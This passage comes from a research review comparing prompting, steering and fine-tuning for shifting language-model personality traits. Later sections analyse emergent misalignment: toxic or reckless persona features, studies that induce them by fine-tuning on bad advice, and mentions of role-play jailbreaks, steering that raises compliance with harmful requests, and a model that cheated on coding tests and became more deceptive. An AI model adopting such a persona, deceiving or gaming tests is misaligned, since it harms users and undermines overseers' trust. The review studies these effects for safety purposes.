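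However, independence depends on whether the methods' errors are related, and methods with the same form can have unrelated errors. In the trait and style example, (2, 0) and (0, 4) are both steering vectors, but one changes only the trait and the other only style. The methods also have different typical weaknesses. Ostermann and colleagues list sensitivity to wording and to the order of examples for prompting, and forgetting and unintended changes in behaviour for full fine-tuning. Poor prompt wording doesn't make forgetting more likely, unless the researcher also uses that prompt to write the training data.

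Researchers can change the materials each method uses, though not the form of the methods. Suppose the prompt shifts trait and style by (2, 4) as before, a steering vector from human letters shifts them by (2, −1), and fine-tuning on transcripts of real service calls shifts them by (2, 0). Scores from the judge that responds only to compliments would then change by +0.4, −0.1 and 0, and the disagreement would show that something was wrong. Scores from a judge that responded only to the trait, at the same rate, would change by +0.2 for all three. That agreement would be much better evidence of a shared trait variable, because the three methods no longer share a change in style.

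## Personality traits compared across the three methods

Few studies have applied prompting, steering and fine-tuning to the same personality traits in the same model. Handa and colleagues did so for all of the Big Five on Gemma-2-2B, and also measured side effects. To test knowledge, they used 350 questions from MMLU. To test social bias, they used BBQ questions that don't contain enough information to answer, so that the right answer is "unknown". The bias score is near 0 for a model with little bias, positive for one that follows stereotypes and negative for one that goes against them. The table gives changes from each method's own baseline:

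| Measure and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score, prompt | +0.91 | +0.50 | +0.97 | +0.24 | +0.81 |
| Trait score, steering | +0.64 | +0.44 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.29 |
| Trait score, LoRA | +0.78 | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.21 | +0.78 |
| MMLU accuracy, prompt | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| MMLU accuracy, steering | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.25 | −0.03 | −0.43 |
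| MMLU accuracy, LoRA | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
| Bias score, prompt | −2.7 | −0.3 | +7.3 | +1.9 | −1.1 |
| Bias score, steering | +5.1 | −29.7 | −29.7 | −1.9 | +22.1 |
| Bias score, LoRA | −9.4 | −6.0 | −14.3 | +22.3 | −12.4 |

All fifteen trait scores rose, as the researchers intended. This is less informative than whether the same traits are easy or hard to change with all three methods, and whether the methods have the same side effects.

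### Which traits are easy to change

Handa and colleagues don't report correlations between methods, but we can calculate them from their table:

| Methods | Trait gains, all five traits | Trait gains without openness | Bias changes, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 0.76 | 0.34 | −0.61 |
| Prompt and LoRA | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| Steering and LoRA | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

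The correlations in the first column mostly disappear when openness is excluded, so they are weak evidence of convergent validity. Gemma-2-2B already scores high on openness without any intervention, which leaves little room for any method to raise the score. We would see the same pattern even if the three methods worked in unrelated ways.

The correlations in the table only illustrate the calculation, because five data points are too few to support a conclusion. With five traits, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and with four traits, 0.95. None of the correlations in the table is significant.

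With openness left out again, the gains from prompting on Gemma and Llama-3-8B correlate at 0.99, and the gains from LoRA on the two models correlate at 0.86. But the gains from prompting and LoRA on the same model correlate at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.06 for Llama. So which traits are easy to change seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The main reason is agreeableness, which the prompt raised less than the other three traits on both models, while LoRA raised it by 0.95 or more.

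The difference could come from the materials rather than the methods themselves, since only the prompt showed examples of all five traits and only steering used low-trait answers. For openness, Handa and colleagues filtered the examples and added a second vector that separates openness from conscientiousness, a step they didn't take for the other traits. The methods also shared a data source, and the classifier that scored the results had selected the steering strengths. Handa and colleagues report no steering results for Llama-3, so we can't check whether steering shows the same pattern on both models.

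They take their results as evidence that personality has several layers, with prompting acting on behaviour, steering on representations and LoRA on the model's structure. This mostly restates where each method intervenes, and it would be true of any trait, even one for which the model had no internal variable.

### Equal scores with unequal side effects

Suppose prompting and steering affected Gemma-2-2B only by raising one agreeableness variable, *z*. The trait score and MMLU accuracy would then both depend only on *z*. If the two methods produced the same trait score, they would have raised *z* to the same level, so they would also have the same effect on MMLU accuracy.

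The prompt and steering raised agreeableness by similar amounts (0.50 and 0.44), but MMLU accuracy fell by 7 percentage points under the prompt and by 45 under steering. At least one of the methods must therefore have changed something besides the internal variable *z*.

Steering might still raise *z* just as the prompt does, and also damage the model. The other traits fit this explanation. Handa and colleagues scaled their vectors to the same length, so we can compare steering strengths within a layer. At layer 15, the loss on MMLU was 3 points at a strength of 110, 14 and 25 points at 200, and 43 points at 250. The loss seems to depend on the steering strength, whichever trait they steered.

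Handa and colleagues steered agreeableness at layer 10, and the 45-point loss is so large that the model probably stopped giving usable answers. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so a model that started below 70% would have ended up doing worse than guessing. They didn't test random vectors of the same length, so we can't tell how much of the loss had nothing to do with agreeableness. If random vectors lowered accuracy by 38 points, the remaining 7 would equal the loss from prompting.

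General damage is a less plausible explanation for the bias scores, because steering raised them for some traits and lowered them for others. Prompting and LoRA also affected bias differently even when they produced nearly equal trait scores. For neuroticism, the prompt raised the bias score by 7.3 and LoRA lowered it by 14.3. For openness, the prompt raised it by 1.9 and LoRA raised it by 22.3. These differences are evidence against the methods changing only one shared variable, though each benchmark figure comes from a single run. The trait score also can't exceed 1, so two methods that both score near 1 may have changed the trait by different amounts.

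### Effects on other traits

Handa and colleagues scored each model only on the trait they were trying to change, so their results can't show discriminant validity.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) provides a more complete matrix for prompts that give a model a persona. It compares different ways of measuring six facets of personality. Measures of the same facet correlated at 0.73 on average, and 68% of 360 tests met all three of Campbell and Fiske's main requirements. On two further datasets, respectfulness passed every test. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity, which psychologists usually place under openness, were the hardest to separate from other facets.

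In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) targeted each of 24 traits, including agreeableness, sycophancy and power-seeking, and measured how each intervention changed all the others. They used system prompts, eight examples in the prompt, LoRA fine-tuning on 50 answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the answers a judge model rated highest for the trait. They didn't test activation steering.

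The interventions were fairly specific, with effects on other traits typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the target. To test whether different methods had the same side effects, Hunter and colleagues ranked the side effects of fine-tuning from most negative to most positive and correlated this ranking with those of other methods on the same model. The correlation was 0.58 for system prompts and 0.42 for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a different model on the same data gave 0.71. As with the Big Five, using the same method on another model gave closer agreement than using another method on the same model.

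Even the correlation of 0.58 may have little to do with the target traits. Hunter and colleagues also predicted each fine-tuning run's side effects from the average effects of the runs that targeted the other traits. This prediction ignores the run's own target, yet it also correlated with the results at 0.58. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average shift largely moved the model back towards its base version. A stricter comparison would subtract each method's average shift and correlate what remains.

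System prompts and fine-tuning may also have agreed partly because they shared materials. Each trait's training answers seem to come from the same pair of opposing system prompts that the researchers used for prompting. But shared materials don't guarantee agreement. Hunter and colleagues took the eight examples in the prompt from the fine-tuning data, and the side effects of these examples correlated with those of fine-tuning at 0.67 on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B but at only 0.16 on the chat version.

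Fine-tuning models on cooperative answers lowered their agreeableness by about half a standard deviation and made them more willing to help with harmful requests. This result is especially hard to reconcile with a single agreeableness variable, because psychologists count cooperation as part of agreeableness and we would expect training for one to raise the other. The training answers may have shown a colder kind of cooperation. If not, the two labels refer to different things in these models.

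Steering vectors can be even less specific. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five vectors meant for different traits all mainly made the model act more autonomously. The vector for persistence had an effect of 0.52 standard deviations on persistence and 1.29 on autonomy. It would have looked moderately successful if the researchers had measured only persistence.

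### Steering and prompting on other targets

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared methods on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They built the steering vectors from contrasting prompts, added them at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers from 0 to 100. They list fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it. These are the average scores:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
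|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply facts. This is plausible, since adding a single vector to every token seems a poor way to convey Marie Curie's biography. If they are right, that is a reason to look for internal variables behind traits rather than behind the model's portrayals of famous people.

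However, steering also made answers much less coherent and relevant. Across all behaviours, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, while prompted answers averaged about 88 and 80. The judge rated the trait separately, so an answer that ignored the question could still get full marks for agreeableness. Less coherent answers might even score higher on some traits. Steering increased hallucination by over 60 points more than prompting did, and a model whose answers no longer address the question may well make things up. Steering with random vectors would test this explanation, but Bas and Novak didn't include this control.

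Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Personality traits had a lower peak score than character types in the search over steering strengths, but scored 24 points higher in the final comparison.

In Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, the scoring penalises this kind of damage. The benchmark tests 500 concepts on Gemma-2 models. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the final score is the harmonic mean:

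score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is close to zero if any one rating is close to zero. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.71, full fine-tuning 0.68, LoRA 0.64 and steering with the usual difference-of-means vector 0.24. Wu and colleagues gave steering an advantage that prompting and fine-tuning didn't have, because they chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept before testing it on separate instructions.

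If steered personality answers were as coherent and relevant as steered answers in general, the same formula would give Bas and Novak's personality results a score of about 56 for steering and about 85 for prompting. Bas and Novak don't report coherence for each category, so the real gap may be smaller. But much of the apparent conflict between the two studies could come from whether the score counts lost coherence and relevance.

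How steering compares with prompting also depends on the targets chosen. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated labels for features inside the model, and many refer to particular words or things rather than broad tendencies. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. On Gemma-2-9B, the score for difference-of-means steering fell from 2.76 at the broadest level to 0.07 at the most detailed. Steering could match or beat prompting on broad targets, though prompting was better overall. This fits Bas and Novak's finding that steering can match prompting on personality traits.

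A direction can also detect a concept well but work poorly for steering. In Wu and colleagues' tests, steering with the difference-of-means direction mostly failed, even though the direction detected concepts in text about as well as a judge model did. Given one text that contained the concept and one that didn't, it scored the first higher 94% of the time.

Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, found something similar for occupations. In both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their occupation vectors were nearly the same at each extraction and differed even between a corporate lawyer and a professor of corporate law. On Qwen, steering raised the share of answers fully in role by up to 23 percentage points and at best matched a role prompt. On Llama, it raised the share by at most 7 points and did about 20 points worse than the prompt. Since the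 vectors were equally stable in both models, finding a stable, distinct vector for a role is weak evidence that steering with it will produce the role.

According to *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), explicit descriptions of personality in a prompt consistently overrode steering with vectors for the Big Five traits. The two methods may act on different variables, or the prompt may push the same variable harder than steering does.

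### Emotions and personality in PsySET

The evaluation by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, which they call PsySET, has the clearest example of equal scores with unequal side effects. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards emotions such as joy and anger. In one set of tests, the model wrote freely, for example by continuing an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o judged which emotion the text expressed. In another, the model chose its current emotion from a list. These four results come from their main comparison:

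| Method | Target emotion in free writing | Target emotion chosen from list | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction only | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Steering at layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| Steering at every layer | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |

The four methods agreed almost perfectly in free writing, but a model steered at every layer hardly ever named on the list the emotion it expressed in most of its writing. If all four methods worked only by changing one emotion variable, equal success in free writing should have meant similar answers on the list. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the gap, since steering at every layer produced text that scored slightly higher on fluency than steering at two layers.

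Prompting scored perfectly on the list, but the prompt names the emotion, so the model only has to repeat it. Steering at layers 16 and 17 scored nearly as high without naming the emotion, which is better evidence that one change inside the model can affect both expression and self-report.

However, how well steering works depends heavily on the text used to build the vector. With the same two layers and the same strength, the model chose the target emotion between 2% and 99% of the time, depending on which labelled dataset the vector came from. The vectors at both extremes succeeded at least 73% of the time in free writing. The gap between LoRA and steering in the table may therefore reflect differences in their training data. Selection may also have affected the comparison, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried more than 15,000 configurations and show only representative ones in their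 main table.

The ranking of methods changed depending on whether personality was measured with a questionnaire, with open-ended answers to everyday situations, or with the essay-trained classifier described earlier. For extraversion, fine-tuning did well on the questionnaire but worse on the other two measures. Steering a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt on the situations and the classifier. Example-based prompts produced the largest differences between introverted and extraverted answers, but nearly all their answers to the situations got the most extreme rating, so the answers seemed to be caricatures.

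Agreeableness was difficult for both fine-tuning and steering. Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain that steering made the model's tone warmer but didn't consistently produce the helpful commitments that score as agreeable on the questionnaire. A classifier that responds to tone could give such a model a high score.

The ranking of methods for agreeableness also changes between studies. LoRA was by far the strongest method on Gemma-2-2B, but in PsySET, fine-tuning was weak on the agreeableness questionnaire. Hunter and colleagues found that in two of three models, system prompts raised agreeableness by at least the study's minimum amount but fine-tuning did not. They used only 50 training answers, and chat models already tend to score high on agreeableness. Because the results depend so much on the data and the test, one method's failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the variable.

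PsySET contains one promising case of agreement between steering and prompting. Making the model joyful by either method increased its compliance with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Neither method targeted compliance, so this is better evidence of a shared variable than if both had simply produced equally joyful stories. The increase may still be partly a scoring error, because Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that the models that grade these tests often misjudge emotional answers.

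### Similar activations

Most of these comparisons rely on the model's text, but *Personality Vector* (2025) compares activations in Llama-3.1-8B. One set comes from a model prompted for a personality and the other from a model fine-tuned for it, with both answering the same questionnaire. The cosine similarity was above 0.90 in every layer, which the paper describes as strong alignment between the two methods.

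The cosine similarity between the prompted and fine-tuned models' activations is weak evidence that the two methods have the same effect, because both models read the same questions and most of their activations have nothing to do with personality. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, one for the question and one for agreeableness. A very agreeable model has (10, 2) and a very disagreeable one has (10, −2). Their cosine similarity is 0.92, although their agreeableness is opposite. Subtracting the original model's activations, say (10, 0), leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The same subtraction for the prompted and fine-tuned models would show whether the two methods had moved the activations in the same direction.

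## The misalignment persona under all three methods

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have used prompting, steering and fine-tuning to target the same persona inside the model. A persona is a type of character that the model can write as.

The hypothesis is that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, and some of them are malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious persona because a stronger one makes the bad advice more probable, and the persona's other behaviour then appears as well. A prompt that asks the model to play a villain, or the right steering vector, would strengthen the same persona directly.

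### A persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues searched for such a persona in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature. Each a is a number for how active that feature is at the current token, and almost all of them are zero. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns to predict words. It had 2.1 million features, and they narrowed these down in three steps:

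1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. They limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
3. They subtracted the same ten directions from the activations of fine-tuned models, which reduced misalignment.

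The most effective feature is called "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o write like a comic villain. It is also very active on role-play jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. So fine-tuning increases this feature's activation, steering with it produces the trait, and some prompts activate it.

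The link to prompting is the weakest of the three. The feature may activate only because the prompt describes a villain, without helping the jailbreak succeed. Suppressing the feature during the jailbreak would test this. Su and colleagues report a similar correlation in their evil-character model. Successful persona jailbreaks moved its activations along an "evil" direction, while direct malicious requests that failed did not. But the harmful text in the jailbroken answers could explain this difference by itself.

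A model prompted to be wrong wrote most of the training answers, so fine-tuning might also have copied the effect of that prompt. Wang and colleagues have good evidence against this. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment, although a score carries far less information about a character than a written answer does. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

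However, the toxic persona feature can become more active without the model showing the trait. When 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was 0%. Misalignment appeared only once the bad share reached a level somewhere between 25% and 75%. A version of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tests also had a more active feature and a misalignment score of 0%, though it became more deceptive. The feature's activation may have to pass a threshold before malice appears, or malice may also require something else.

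The ten features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. No fine-tuned model showed the same mix of misbehaviours as any single feature produced. If these features are the relevant variables, the misalignment score combines several of them.

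### Tracing the features to text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They compared models trained on harmful answers with models trained on harmless answers in the same field, to exclude changes that any training in that field would cause. They then picked about 30 features per model by hand from the 200 that rose most in each field, looking for descriptions that mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery.

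About a fifth of the chosen features produced misalignment when used for steering. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one of them made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with random features from the same top 200. The highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones, so trying many features doesn't by itself explain the result.

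Two other findings are harder to reconcile with fine-tuning working through these features. Features that rose more during fine-tuning weren't more effective for steering. Steering with the features that produced the most misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B also didn't reliably remove it from the fine-tuned versions. However, strengthening a different feature, one for the assistant's role, cut misalignment from 23% to 2% in a Llama model trained on bad medical advice. So a direction that suppresses misalignment isn't necessarily the one through which fine-tuning produced it.

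Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic or cynical blog posts. This fits the idea that models pick up malicious characters from ordinary writing, but doesn't prove it. The developers haven't published the models' training data, so the documents came from an open substitute. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

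Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, which were lightly edited human text. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Gemma 3 fine-tuned on these gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers and under 10% incoherent ones. Under the same settings, questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers. The villainous content therefore contributed to the misalignment, but so did the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing.

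Training on the unedited documents made the targeted feature more active in 21 of 23 cases but didn't produce a coherent malicious assistant. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant rather than teach a new one. A model's villain feature can be active when it writes about a villain, even if its assistant remains harmless.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

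Both of these studies chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, worked in the opposite order. The study extracted a set of directions from the untouched Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved them before fine-tuning any model for the main tests. The extraction has four steps:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
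2. The model reads the question and that answer twice more. One reading follows a system prompt about a writer who gives "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other follows a prompt about a careful and helpful writer. The answer is identical, token for token, in both.
3. The researcher averages the residual stream over the answer in each reading and subtracts the careful average from the reckless one.
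4. After doing this for 12 questions in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code), the researcher keeps the four directions per field that account for most of the differences.

With the usual recipe for a steering vector, the high-trait answers may also be longer or contain more compliments. Those differences can't arise here because the words are the same, but the system prompts still differ, and their wording may affect the model's activations. The extraction also doesn't show that the model would behave recklessly, because the model writes nothing during it.

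The directions from the four fields were similar. Nadaf measured the overlap between two subspaces as an average squared cosine, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size. The subspace for code overlapped with the others too, although reckless code and reckless medical advice have little in common on the surface.

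That similarity alone isn't evidence of a persona. When Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, the subspaces from the four fields overlapped even more, at 0.80, because a formal register is much the same in any field. The overlap between the persona and style directions is more informative. It was 0.18, compared with 0.10 between the persona and topic directions. About four-fifths of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace, but the overlap is still far above the 0.002 expected by chance, so the reckless persona evidently involves some change in writing style.

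### Adding and removing the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted up to four directions separately at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Steering used only the first direction at each layer, u, scaled to the typical length of the residual stream there, s:

h ← h + αsu

A strength of 0.3 means that the vector is 30% as long as a typical activation. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% at a strength of 0.10 to 0.3% at 0.15, 5.6% at 0.20, 19.8% at 0.25 and 45.4% at 0.30. At each of these strengths, at least 98% of the answers were coherent, and a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. At 0.5, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent, but 87% of the coherent ones were misaligned.

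For the opposite test, Nadaf fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice and removed the persona directions at every token throughout training:

h ← h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer. If the only persona direction lay along the second coordinate of a three-number activation, removing it would change (2, 5, 1) to (2, 0, 1). Nadaf removed the directions during training but not during testing, so any difference had to come from what the weights had learned.

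The table shows this result alongside those of Nadaf's other interventions. The training setups differ, so each row is best judged against its own comparisons.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With random directions | With no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction to the untouched model | 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Projecting out the subspace during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
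| Projecting it out after fine-tuning | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Removing it from the weight gradients | 26.6% | not tested | 26.7% |
| Keeping only its part of the weight gradients | 11.5% | not tested | 26.7% |

The fall from 27.7% to 0.0% is the largest effect reported in these studies for removing a persona. The judge model rated alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. More than four-fifths of the fine-tuned model's answers scored exactly 20 or 30, so a slightly stricter or more lenient judge would have given a very different rate from 27.7%. But the fall doesn't depend on the cut-off, because average alignment also rose by 59 points.

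The random control is weaker than the table suggests. The residual stream in this model has 5,120 dimensions, so four random directions hold on average less than 0.1% of its squared length, and removing them hardly changes anything. The persona directions hold much more. Removing any four directions that the model uses heavily might have prevented misalignment, and Nadaf acknowledges that the study has no control for this. A fairer control would remove directions unrelated to recklessness along which ordinary activations vary as much as they do along the persona directions. The study also drew only one random subspace, though it trained three models with it.

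Another possible objection is that removing the persona subspace may have disrupted the assistant in general, because the subspace overlaps with a direction that separates the model's usual assistant character from other characters (the average cosine is 0.57). Nadaf repeated the training after taking the assistant direction out of the persona subspace, and misalignment was still 0.0%. That rules out this one direction as the explanation. The result also held for a second pass through the training data and for a model trained on reckless sports advice.

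### Why the removal results disagree

The projection that prevented broad misalignment also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, which was giving reckless financial advice. The fine-tuned model gave such advice about 90% of the time without the projection and never with it. The projection would therefore not have helped a developer who wanted the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment.

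Nadaf's explanation is that reckless financial advice is itself an expression of the persona. The projection might instead have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Nadaf had a test for whether a model can still portray a bad author on request, but didn't run it on this model.

A third possibility is that the model learned the bad behaviour without a change in the persona variable, and that switching the projection off before the test hid it. Suppose the persona variable is normally at −4, meaning cautious. During training, the projection holds it at 0, and the model learns to give reckless advice under that condition. When the projection ends, the variable returns to −4 and the model is cautious again. Testing the model with the projection still on would show whether this is right.

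Projecting the subspace out of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. Nadaf concludes that misalignment needs the subspace to form, but that its expression depends only partly on the subspace. Another possible explanation is that the projection was too weak, since it acted at three of the 48 layers and the layers in between could have restored what it removed. If the third explanation above is correct, the figures of 100% and 36% don't conflict, because only the second measures how much of a trained model's behaviour depends on the subspace.

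The result of the weight-gradient test is easier to explain. Nadaf trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of every gradient update that would make them write along the persona directions. This made no difference to misalignment, but a model can change a variable indirectly. For example, training might make layer 20 write a new signal elsewhere in the residual stream, and layer 22 might already turn that signal into recklessness. The persona variable would then rise even though no update wrote to it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fine-tuning works through the persona, but it does show that blocking direct writes to the persona directions isn't enough to prevent misalignment.

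Keeping only the part of each update that writes along the persona directions still produced 11.5% misaligned answers, and about half of the finance answers were still reckless. So writing directly along these directions can produce some of the effect.

Editing the weights after extraction also failed. Nadaf removed the persona directions from six of the untouched model's matrices and then steered it. Steering clearly raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones at the same strength as before the edit. About 97% of a newly extracted persona direction lay in the subspace that the edit should have cleared, presumably because the other layers still wrote to it. These tests measured the probabilities of fixed answers, and the edited model didn't generate any answers.

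All of these results come from one 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the well-known emergent misalignment contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational purpose. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8% to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The persona results therefore concern bad advice and may not extend to code.

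### The evidence for each of the four claims

**Claim 1: stable behaviour.** Emergent misalignment spreads beyond the training topic, but unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned six models on bad advice or insecure code and tested them on 822 prompts from real users. They measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average of the training prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the average correlation was −0.07.

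The correlation is probably weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. The trend is still clear enough that the misalignment score depends heavily on which questions a researcher asks. The share of misaligned answers from Nadaf's fine-tuned model likewise ranged from zero on some questions to almost half on others.

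**Claim 2 (the same quantity).** Models trained on different kinds of bad advice seem to change in the same way. Nadaf compared the average activation shifts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means the same direction, while random weight changes scored 0.11.

Training on insecure code produces a different misalignment direction from training on medical advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. The format of the data explains part of the low similarity. In a Qwen model, training on medical advice rewritten as programming exercises with the same content gave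 a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the one from the original advice. Different vectors can move the same variable, so low similarity doesn't rule out a shared one. But the increase in misalignment is hard to explain if each direction contains little besides that variable.

Li and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning differs fundamentally from prompting, because an evil system prompt showed no trend with distance from the training data. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, they had selected the 822 prompts because an evil system prompt made another model answer them in an evil way, which makes a trend harder to detect. Second, one variable could explain both results if a system prompt raises it everywhere while fine-tuning raises it most on questions like the training data. A LoRA update can do this because its effect depends on the input. Measuring the variable on each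 prompt under both methods would test this explanation.

Nadaf's training experiment is still the best evidence that prompting and fine-tuning act on the same internal variable. Nadaf derived the subspace from system prompts alone, yet removing it stopped fine-tuning on a separate dataset from producing misalignment. This is much stronger evidence than agreement between methods that share their materials, but the conclusion depends on a control for heavily used directions, which the experiment lacked.

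For fine-tuning, the evidence for claim 3, that the persona is a mediator, is good but incomplete. The 36% reduction shows that part of the misalignment depended on the subspace. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) tested mediation in another way, using three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on the same three kinds of advice. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads they tried, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three models. Three random sets of five would almost never share even one head.

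They then let the fine-tuned models write answers while replacing the outputs of their top five heads with those of the original model:

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the heads removed between 41% and 75% of the misalignment without making the answers less coherent. Copying the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another also restored most of their effect on which fixed answers the model preferred. The three models therefore produce misalignment partly through the same components. However, the test used only nine questions, and replacing a head undoes everything fine-tuning changed in it, which may include more than the persona. The training method also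 matters. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved a model opposite ways along its persona direction.

The decisive test for prompting is missing. Nadaf used the reckless and careful system prompts to find the subspace, but didn't project the subspace out while the model answered under the reckless prompt. If the model still gave reckless answers, the subspace would carry information about the prompt without being how the prompt produces those answers. This experiment needs no training and would take far less computing power than the ones Nadaf ran.

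**Claim 4: a variable the model already had, uses, and keeps separate.** The subspace existed before the fine-tuning on bad advice. Nadaf extracted it from a post-trained model, so pre-training may not have created it, but that doesn't matter for this claim.

Fine-tuning may also do more than raise an existing variable. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful training damages the model's ability to tell personas apart. After such training, models in four families gave more extreme and less consistent answers to questionnaires when playing different characters. In the harmfully trained Qwen3-235B, activations under different persona prompts also varied along fewer dimensions than in the original model or in one trained on harmless data. The two accounts are compatible, because a misaligned persona that stays active under every prompt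 would make all the other characters more alike.

There is little evidence that models use the persona variable in ordinary conversations. The original Qwen model gave no misaligned answers, so removing the subspace couldn't reduce their number. A better test would be to remove the subspace and check whether the model's everyday advice on medicines or investments becomes more or less cautious.

It is also unclear which trait the variable represents. Nadaf's system prompts described reckless guidance, the training data contained reckless advice, and the judge gave low alignment scores to answers that endorsed harm. A variable for recklessness rather than malice could explain most of the results. Scoring the steered answers with Wang and colleagues' stricter definition of misalignment would help separate the two, as would checking whether steering with the same direction also makes the model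 more sycophantic or sarcastic.

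## Reading disagreement and testing for a shared cause

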